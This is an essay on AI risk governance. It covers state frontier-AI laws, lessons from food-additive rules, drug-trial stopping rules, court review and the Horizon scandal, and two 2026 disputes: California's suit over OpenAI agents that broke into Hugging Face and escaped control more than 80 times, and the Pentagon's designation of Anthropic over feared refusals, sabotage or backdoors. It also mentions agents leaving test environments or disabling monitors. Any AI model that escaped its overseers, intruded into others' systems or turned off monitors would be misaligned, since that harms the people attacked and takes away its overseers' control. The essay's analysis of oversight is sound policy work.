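Under the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a large developer could not have released a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through either a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

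Industry groups objected that developers couldn't foresee every harm and would probably keep their most advanced models out of New York, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended law omits the ban (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

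The complaint about foresight was overstated, because the clause covered only unreasonable risks. But the clause set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", so a cautious company might have withheld a harmless model. New York also gave up a rule that none of the three state laws now has, under which evidence of danger could count against a release even if the developer had been honest. Under that rule, a court in the invented case could have considered whether it was reasonable to release a model that solved six in ten problems in a better test.

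### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers' safety frameworks tie their triggers to dangerous abilities. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. No pause followed, but in May 2025 a milder trigger led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help with chemical or biological weapons, though it hadn't established that it would. Acting on that doubt was sensible, since the safeguards were far less burdensome than a ban and the possible harm was very large.

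Anthropic removed its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not in February 2026, citing competition. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already had a similar exception, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies' concern about rivals is reasonable, but their triggers become weakest when competition is most intense, which is also when a developer is most tempted to misjudge its own model.

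SB 53 gives these thresholds some legal force, but a developer that expects to cross one can still raise it first. Lawmakers could make this harder without choosing the thresholds. They could require that a weakened threshold take effect only after 90 days and never apply to models already in training, so that a developer couldn't change it for a model that was about to cross it.

### The Delaney clause

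Congress has tried removing regulators' discretion altogether. In 1958 it required companies to show that food additives were safe before selling them. A clause secured by Representative James Delaney barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any additive that appropriate tests had found "to induce cancer in man or animal". The permitted level was zero, and the FDA couldn't weigh the size of the risk or the additive's benefits. In principle, an outsider could overrule both the manufacturer and the agency with one sound animal study.

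The rule became stricter over time, although its wording stayed the same, because chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces and laboratories fed animals very large doses. In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve two dyes for cosmetics and external medicines under a version of the clause that covers colourings. The agency estimated a user's lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 9 million for one dye and 1 in 19 billion for the other. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court held that the law had no exception for trivial risks.

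If such a trigger allows no exceptions, legislators may override it, as Congress did with saccharin. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats whose diet was 5% saccharin, and the FDA proposed a ban. The FDA had already taken cyclamate off the market, so the ban would have removed the only artificial sweetener left for people with diabetes. Congress blocked the ban that November and required warning labels instead. Researchers later traced the tumours to a process that doesn't occur in people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

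For pesticides, the clause could increase risk. It kept some newer chemicals with a slight cancer risk out of processed food, while older and more dangerous ones, approved under looser standards, stayed in use. The US National Research Council described this "Delaney paradox" in 1987. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" that no harm will result.

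The clause still applies to additives and colourings, and outsiders still use it. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew permission for the dye Red No. 3 in food after campaign groups petitioned it. The dye causes thyroid tumours in male rats, but the FDA said that the mechanism doesn't occur in humans and that the evidence didn't show a danger to them. This was a full override of the agency's own judgement of the risk. If this was a mistake, it probably did little harm, because the dye only adds colour and manufacturers have substitutes.

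Yet the FDA had accepted the rat evidence by 1990, when it banned the dye in cosmetics. It allowed the dye in sweets for another 35 years, under a law that was meant to leave it no choice but to ban it. Even when a rule is automatic, someone must be able to force officials to apply it.

A similar clause for AI might ban any model that gives any help with a biological weapon. It would cover nearly every model that can explain basic microbiology, and as tests improved, they would detect slight help from models that had previously passed. A workable threshold has to be based on how much the model adds to what people can already do without it.

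### Stopping rules in drug trials

Medical researchers use limits that leave more room for judgement. A large drug trial usually has a monitoring board of doctors and statisticians who don't work for the sponsor, the company or agency paying for the trial. Patients and their doctors don't know who is receiving the drug, but the board sees the results for each group at agreed times. The researchers set limits for benefit and harm before the results come in, and the board normally recommends stopping the trial if the data cross one. The sponsor makes the formal decision, but it would have trouble defending a refusal to regulators and ethics committees.

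In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats can precede sudden death. Many specialists were so confident the drugs helped that they thought it unethical to give patients a placebo. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives, and in April 1989 its board advised stopping two of them. By the first published count, 56 of 730 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo.

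The limits have to allow for the number of times the board looks at the data. Suppose 1,000 trials each test a drug that does nothing, and a board stops a trial when a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If the board looks once, at the end, 50 trials produce a false alarm. If it looks five times at equal intervals, 50 trials stop at the first look and another 33 at the second. By the fifth look, 142 have stopped, so the false-alarm rate is almost three times the 5% the board intended. The total would be 226 (1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%) if every look used entirely new data, but it is lower because each look includes all the earlier data.

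The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using a limit of about 1.6% at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that are extremely strict early, when there is little data, and approach 5% at the end. Both methods bring the total back to about 50.

| Look | False alarms so far, with a 5% limit each time | O'Brien–Fleming limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 83 | 0.13% |
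| 3 | 107 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 126 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 142 | 4.1% |

An AI regulator that checked a harmless model's incident rate every month would have the same problem. It should decide beforehand how often to check, and require stronger evidence at each check if it plans more of them. A trigger should also specify how many test attempts count, so that a developer can't rerun a test until the model passes.

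The 5% convention reflects a choice about how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers. The Women's Health Initiative, which tested hormone therapy in 16,608 women, allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit and a 5% chance of wrongly finding harm. Its board recommended stopping the trial in 2002 after breast cancers crossed the limit for harm. A regulator should accept a far higher chance of a false alarm when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

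Drug trials also have advantages that AI regulation lacks, because they compare two similar groups and deaths are easy to count. A regulator cannot wait for enough AI catastrophes to cross a statistical limit, but it could set a limit for more frequent events, such as agents leaving a test environment or disabling a monitor.

### Fixed inspections or the inspector's judgement

Triggers determine when officials act, but officials also have to decide where to look. In an experiment reported in 2018, Duflo and colleagues tested the value of that discretion with Gujarat's pollution regulator and a sample of 960 industrial plants. They roughly doubled the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen half of the plants and assigned the extra visits at random, while the regulator continued to choose its other visits.

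The extra inspections achieved little, because the random visits turned up fewer of the extreme polluters that the regulator was prepared to punish. Duflo and colleagues then modelled the regulator's choices and estimated that half the plants would normally get less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In their simulations, visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

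This is good evidence against spreading inspections evenly when officials have useful suspicions, but weaker evidence for trusting officials in general, because the model assumes that the regulator wants to cut pollution as much as it can. That may not hold for a government that is also promoting an industry. A few random checks would protect against favouritism and show whether the officials' suspicions were accurate. For AI, a law could require a basic examination of every frontier developer and let the regulator choose where to spend the rest of its time.

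### Fines and California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, and only the attorney general can sue to impose them. The smallest company covered takes in about $1.4 million a day, so paying the fine may be worthwhile if breaking a rule brings a profitable release forward by a week.

From January 2027, Illinois will forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. According to Morrison Foerster, the statement lists business names, addresses, owners and contacts, and operating without it can cost $1,000 a day. Under this rule, a developer could have to stop because it had not filed the statement, but not because its model was dangerous.

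California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used older, more general laws. On November 16, 2026, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance because the potential harm outweighs its social value, which comes close to asking a judge to compare L with C.

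The state's investigation has produced evidence that outside evaluators lacked. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found (KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)). This figure comes from OpenAI and counts losses of control, not confirmed attacks. Bonta's office complained that OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions, even though the state had served a subpoena (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

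OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar break-ins, so OpenAI may have a fair objection to being singled out, but that doesn't show its testing was safe. OpenAI also deserves some credit for its openness, since a company may disclose less if it expects every disclosure to be cited in a lawsuit.

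The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has named. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. The other requests matter much more. Bonta wants the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order OpenAI to change its practices. An order to change its practices would override OpenAI's judgement of risk, but no court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

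General laws allowed the state to sue even though the attack fell outside SB 53's definition of an incident. But under such laws, a developer can't tell in advance exactly which precautions will satisfy a court. Enforcement is also slow. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a trial could take years, although a judge can order temporary measures sooner.

### The proposed emergency shutdown

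California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the largest developers to build in a "kill switch". Its successor, SB 53, doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down, as a California Assembly analysis noted while the Assembly was considering the bill. After the break-ins of summer 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how to require a kill switch (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)).

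In November, California proposed requiring developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. State officials could order a halt if there were evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance. CalMatters describes the power as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system itself.

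The best argument for the power to order a shutdown is speed. Bonta's suit may eventually change how OpenAI tests its models, but it can't interrupt an attack. The state could also base an order on outside evidence, because licensed verifiers would give it their unredacted findings. An evaluator who found something alarming would no longer depend on the developer's executives to act on it.

Rules of this kind also restrain governments, because an official who must name a threat, choose the mildest remedy and defend it before a judge has less room to act on politics or alarm. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to halt foreign use of its Mythos and Fable models. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) took this as further evidence that everyone involved needs a more stable regulatory system.

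A mistaken order to stop a system would start doing harm before any judge saw the evidence. Businesses and hospitals may rely on a model for routine work, and halting it everywhere at once could itself be dangerous. Officials would feel the most pressure to look decisive just after a frightening incident, when the facts are least clear. They would also be relying on forecasts that even specialists dispute. An order that lapsed after, say, 48 hours unless a judge extended it would limit the harm.

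A developer might also evade an order to stop a system by keeping a dangerous model inside the company under another name, or by stopping the named model and running a near copy. To prevent this, an order would have to cover the dangerous ability or activity as well as the product. Once people outside the company have copied a model's weights, no order to the developer can shut down those copies.

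Timing is the hardest problem. According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only afterwards. By then, even a state official with full authority to stop the agents would have been too late. To stop an attack that fast, the developer needs a cut-off that works automatically when its own monitors raise an alarm. The state's most useful power may be to make the developer install one and prove that it works.

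## Correcting a government's own judgement

Under California's proposal, a developer could ask a judge to suspend a shutdown order. The judge would then review a government's risk judgement, which is usually harder to challenge than a company's. The government may hold the only evidence and keep it secret, as the White House does with its framework for vetting models. It often wrote the rule it is applying, and may be able to rewrite that rule when the evidence goes against it. No regulator oversees it. People who think a government is wrong can sue it, ask a legislature to investigate, or turn to another government that has reached a different conclusion.

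### What American judges check

A 1946 law lets American courts set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained what those words mean in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically, and estimated that this could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new president, its road-safety agency dropped the rule before it took effect. Carmakers planned to use automatic belts in nearly all their cars, and the agency reasoned that drivers would detach them, so the rule might save few lives.

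Insurance companies sued, and all nine justices found the decision arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags, which it could have done even if the belts were useless. The Court held that a decision is arbitrary if the agency relies on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be a matter of expert opinion.

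The Court sent the decision back to the agency without ordering anyone to install airbags, and the agency could have dropped the rule again for better reasons. Instead, the department issued a new version in 1984, and in 1991 Congress made airbags compulsory. The agency estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017, although carmakers might have installed many of them anyway.

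Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the same justices had shown how far they would defer to an agency. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, environmentalists challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for telling its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would leak nothing, though nobody had built such a repository. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption, and held that judges must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The Commission had discussed the uncertainty openly and had deliberately overestimated some other releases, which made the assumption more defensible. The United States still has no permanent repository for waste from its power plants, so nobody has been able to check the prediction.

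A judge can therefore notice that an agency ignored an option or contradicted its own data, but will rarely decide whether the agency's forecast is right. Suppose a federal agency cleared the model in the invented case without mentioning the university's result of six in ten. A court could well send the decision back to the agency. If the agency had discussed the result and given a plausible reason for rejecting it, the court would probably let the decision stand, even if most experts disagreed with the agency.

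The Supreme Court changed part of this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. They now decide for themselves what a statute means, but the Court noted that the 1946 law still requires deference to agencies on facts and policy. A judge no longer has to accept an agency's definition of "catastrophic risk", but still has to defer, within the limits of *State Farm*, to its finding that a particular model poses one. Both sides therefore have a reason to present a dispute about evidence as one about what the statute means.

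### How the EPA's greenhouse gas finding came and went

Sometimes an agency refuses to make a judgement at all. In 1999 campaign groups asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, arguing that it lacked the power to regulate them and that doing so would be unwise anyway, partly because the science was uncertain. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Clean Air Act covers these gases. The EPA could decline to regulate them only if it found that they don't contribute to climate change, or gave a reasonable explanation of why it couldn't or wouldn't decide whether they do. The Court left the scientific question to the EPA but required the agency to base its answer on the statute.

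The government could still stall. That December the EPA emailed the White House a finding of danger, but officials there declined to open the message. The agency did not issue its "endangerment finding" until December 2009, under another president, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2012.

On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed the endangerment finding, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes the wider aim as impeding the regulation of these gases under the Clean Air Act. The EPA's 2025 proposal had also disputed the science, and the National Academies of Sciences had replied that the evidence was stronger than in 2009. The final rule dropped the scientific challenge (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026, *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*) and relied on legal arguments instead. *The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission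 of the Endangerment Finding* reports that the EPA now reads the act as excluding greenhouse gases from the pollutants it can regulate in this way, and argues that Congress never authorised a policy with such large economic effects.

This change made the scientific evidence much less useful to the EPA's critics, because a climate study can't refute a claim about what a statute means. But after *Loper Bright*, judges don't have to defer to the EPA on that claim, and Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) identifies tensions between the agency's reasoning and the 2007 ruling.

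One of the EPA's arguments does depend on evidence. Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards* reports that the agency used climate modelling to conclude that eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would barely affect global temperature, which would make the standards futile. It is fair to ask whether a rule achieves enough to justify its cost, even when the danger is real. But E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* reports that environmental groups complain the EPA relied on modelling the public hadn't seen. The Supreme Court had also already pointed out in 2007 that agencies rarely solve a very large problem with a single rule.

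States, health groups and some industry groups have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. In June the judges were still setting dates for written arguments, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) reports that analysts expect the case to reach the Supreme Court.

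### Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk?

In 2026 two federal courts reviewed the US government's claim that Anthropic, an AI company, endangered national security. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used the company's Claude models under a contract that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses.

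On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic thought that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the department was overlooking this danger. The department thought Anthropic might sabotage or restrict its systems, which Anthropic considered a false alarm. The courts ruled only on the second dispute, not on whether Claude would be safe to use in an autonomous weapon.

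The government's technical case came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, or might contain hidden biases and backdoors. In a court declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

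Judge Rita Lin rejected the government's case on August 27, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down Claude once the model is running on the department's systems. It also can't see what the department asks the model. A deployed model stays the same until the department installs a new one, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model first.

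A week after his first declaration, Michael filed another that no longer mentioned a mid-operation shutdown and discussed only the risk from updates. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. According to Lin, that left only the government's distrust of Anthropic, which it based on the company's criticism in the press and questions about military use.

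Lin applied the *State Farm* test and found the designation arbitrary because the government's reasons were implausible and contradicted the evidence, and nothing showed that it had considered milder measures. The timing also suggested that officials had written the reasons to fit the decision, since Michael finished the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. Lin also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She struck down this designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

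The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. He pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that Claude had refused some tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in a military operation abroad.

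| | California ruling | Appeals ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct the law covers | Sabotage or other subversion | Sabotage or other manipulation |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| View of the evidence | No basis to expect sabotage | Reasonable to fear that Claude would refuse a task |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

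The statutes explain much of the difference. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says the appeals court read "manipulate" to cover training a model to refuse tasks, whatever the motive. On that reading, Anthropic proved the government's case by being open about its restrictions.

The judges also treated the same facts differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim about deployed models, but that the majority was satisfied because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin had looked more closely at the incidents. The refusals she examined came from an ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's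 role in the operation abroad, but the company's chief executive had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

The majority's concern had some merit. Officials can't inspect a model well enough to rule out a refusal at a terrible moment. If a refusal could get soldiers killed and another supplier is available, even a small chance of one justifies switching. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

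But this is mainly a reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the department was free to do. A designation also bars other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. The majority doubted that the designation did much extra damage, noting that investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion. Reviewing the department's uses of Claude one system at a time would have been the best way to find out how large the risk was, but the majority also accepted that the department could make a "clean break" with Anthropic instead.

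Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage and deception, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor in this position must accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". A developer that expects such treatment may be slower to tell the government that its model isn't safe for some purpose.

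Neither court estimated how likely Claude was to fail in use or compared it with its rivals. Lin didn't need to, because the government had abandoned its main technical claim and she could judge the rest from dates, emails and changes in its account. *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026) argued that courts should distinguish genuine security judgements from pretexts, and Lin's approach is a practical way to do that. It would be much less useful against officials who sincerely believed a bad estimate and had documented it carefully.

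The department reviewed its own decision and reaffirmed it on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won a partial override. The wider bans are blocked, but the department can still exclude Claude from its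 systems and from contractors' work on them.

### The Post Office and its Horizon software

A British court examined a public body's technical claims much more closely in 2019, but only after twenty years of harm. The government-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, and the Post Office itself had prosecuted about 700 of them.

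The law of evidence made it hard for defendants in these cases to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. This avoids needless argument over routine records such as till receipts. But a subpostmaster who blamed Horizon needed its error records to challenge the presumption, and Fujitsu held them. Seema Misra's lawyers asked for more data before her trial in 2010 and didn't get all of it. A jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

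The presumption also encouraged a statistical mistake. To use invented numbers, suppose that in one year a software fault creates a false shortfall in 1 branch in 1,000, and theft causes a real shortfall in another 1 in 1,000. Horizon is then right about 99.9% of branches, but half of the shortfalls it shows are false. This example shows why the Post Office couldn't defend an individual accusation by pointing to the system's overall reliability.

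In 2012, after pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate. Their interim report in July 2013 found no evidence so far of system-wide problems, but disclosed two faults that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office emphasised the first finding. Second Sight later criticised it for accusing people without first looking for the causes of shortfalls, and complained that it was withholding documents. As Second Sight's client, the Post Office was able to end the contract in March 2015, shortly before the final report was due.

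The Post Office had another warning in July 2013, when Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised it, wrote that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence for the prosecution without disclosing faults he knew about. Clarke thought this put the Post Office in breach of its duties to the court. The people it had prosecuted did not see his advice until 2020.

Alan Bates and 554 others, most of them subpostmasters, finally sued the Post Office together. Outside investors paid for the case, so the claimants could afford a computer expert to work through Fujitsu's records. On December 16, 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that software faults had caused false shortfalls many times, and he compared the Post Office's defence of Horizon to insisting that the earth is flat. He found the original version "not remotely robust", although he thought the one in use by 2019 was far better. He also found that Fujitsu's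 staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

Fraser could go further than the American judges because he had to decide for himself whether the faults in Horizon existed and what they did, rather than whether the Post Office's belief in the system was reasonable. He heard evidence from both sides' experts, and a technical appendix to his judgment works through the faults one by one. People who want a court to examine the technical evidence this thoroughly may therefore do better to claim damages, if the law lets them, than to challenge an official decision.

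The legal and funding costs of establishing the facts took most of the Post Office's £57.75 million settlement. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024, a few months after a television drama had made the scandal a national issue.

Bringing back the old requirement in full would slow down simple cases. Under a better rule, anyone who relies on software to accuse someone would first have to disclose the software's known faults and error logs. Such a rule matters for AI too, because an agency that blocks a model because of an automated test may be the only one that knows how often the test goes wrong.

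### Auditors, inspectors and committees

A legislature can challenge a government's judgement more freely than judges can. It can demand documents, withhold money or change the law, and its auditors can often see evidence that critics can't. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot missiles had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles they had engaged. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage of the interception attempts and argued that Patriots had destroyed few warheads, if any. The Army replied that such footage was unreliable.

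By 1992 the Army had lowered its own claim to about 70% success in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit body (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), then examined the Army's records. It found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The true rate could have been higher, but the Army had collected too little data for anyone to be sure. Still, the auditors showed that the official figures went well beyond the evidence. The Army couldn't dismiss its own records as easily as it had dismissed Postol's footage.

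The GAO can't compel an agency to change anything. Agencies carry out roughly three quarters of its recommendations within four years, but these presumably include many they did not object to. Congress also had its own scientists in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995. The GAO has since taken on some of that office's work.

Inspectors general work inside federal agencies and report both to the agency's head and to Congress. They know where the records are, but their independence has limits. The EPA's inspector general criticised the agency's slow response in Flint, but only after the city's water supply had changed. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate those who had sued. The defense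 secretary can also cite national security to block an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, as long as Congress is told. That exception will probably cover some of the most important government judgements about AI.

Legislators can also have good evidence and not use it. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged in a classified report that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for rockets, and the report included their dissent. Congress authorised a war that month, and few members are thought to have read the full report. In March 2003 international inspectors told the United Nations that they had found no sign of a revived programme, and the United States invaded within two weeks. In July 2004, sixteen months after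 the invasion, the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the evidence didn't support most of the report's main judgements.

Congress has not examined the Anthropic designation closely either. One of the two laws required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he sent six identical letters that left this out. Congress didn't ask for more. A committee could also have the GAO examine the White House's secret framework for vetting models. Auditors with security clearances could check whether its tests are sound without publishing the questions. In practice, a GAO review usually requires the support of the majority party, which in late 2026 is the president's.

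### When Washington and the states disagree

On September 14, 2026, Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. His position has since shifted. In October he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

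If the president is underestimating the danger of AI, it's hard to see how a court could correct him. Judges can review an agency's decision, but not an opinion in a speech. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court could require the EPA to justify not regulating greenhouse gases because the Clean Air Act requires the agency to regulate pollutants it judges to be dangerous. No federal statute yet gives an agency a similar duty for frontier AI models.

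A state can act on its own judgement instead. On September 18, four days after Trump's remark, Governor Newsom of California issued the executive order that led to the expert panel's recommendations in November. Random Lengths News reports that he asked the experts to consider, among other things, placing outside verifiers inside AI companies. According to TheWrap, Newsom accused the federal government of an "abject failure" to create meaningful oversight. His criticism leaves out the voluntary federal testing of models, but no federal law requires companies to report dangerous incidents.

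Trump and his allies have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In an executive order of December 2025, Trump created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considers too burdensome. Cancelling a state law takes an act of Congress, such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

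The federal case is better than its critics allow. Developers sell the same models everywhere, so one strict state can in effect regulate the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Federal testers also have access to classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state office lacks. And many regulators would produce many false alarms. Suppose several states each ran an independent version of the test in the worked example, which flags 60% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, and any of them could take a model off the national market:

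| States testing | Dangerous models that at least one state flags | Harmless models that at least one state flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 94% | 14% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 92% |

The first two rows also support the states' best argument. If the federal government is the only judge and its test misses a danger, nobody else will catch it. With three judges, the share of dangerous models that get through falls from 40% to 6%. Congress has had years to pass a national standard and hasn't, so for now pre-emption would replace state rules with very little. The countries that grounded the 737 MAX showed that another jurisdiction can act while the responsible government is still defending its own judgement.

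The states would add less in both directions than the table suggests, because their shared template could lead them to make the same mistakes.

The argument about false alarms also depends on what a state does with its judgement. Under the present laws, a mistake mostly means an unnecessary report, and federal officials can read the reports too. If Congress pre-empted these laws, it would lose a source of evidence and gain little. Congress has a much better case for limiting a state's power to shut down a model, because a single mistake could cut off users across the country. It could, for example, let only a federal court extend an emergency halt.
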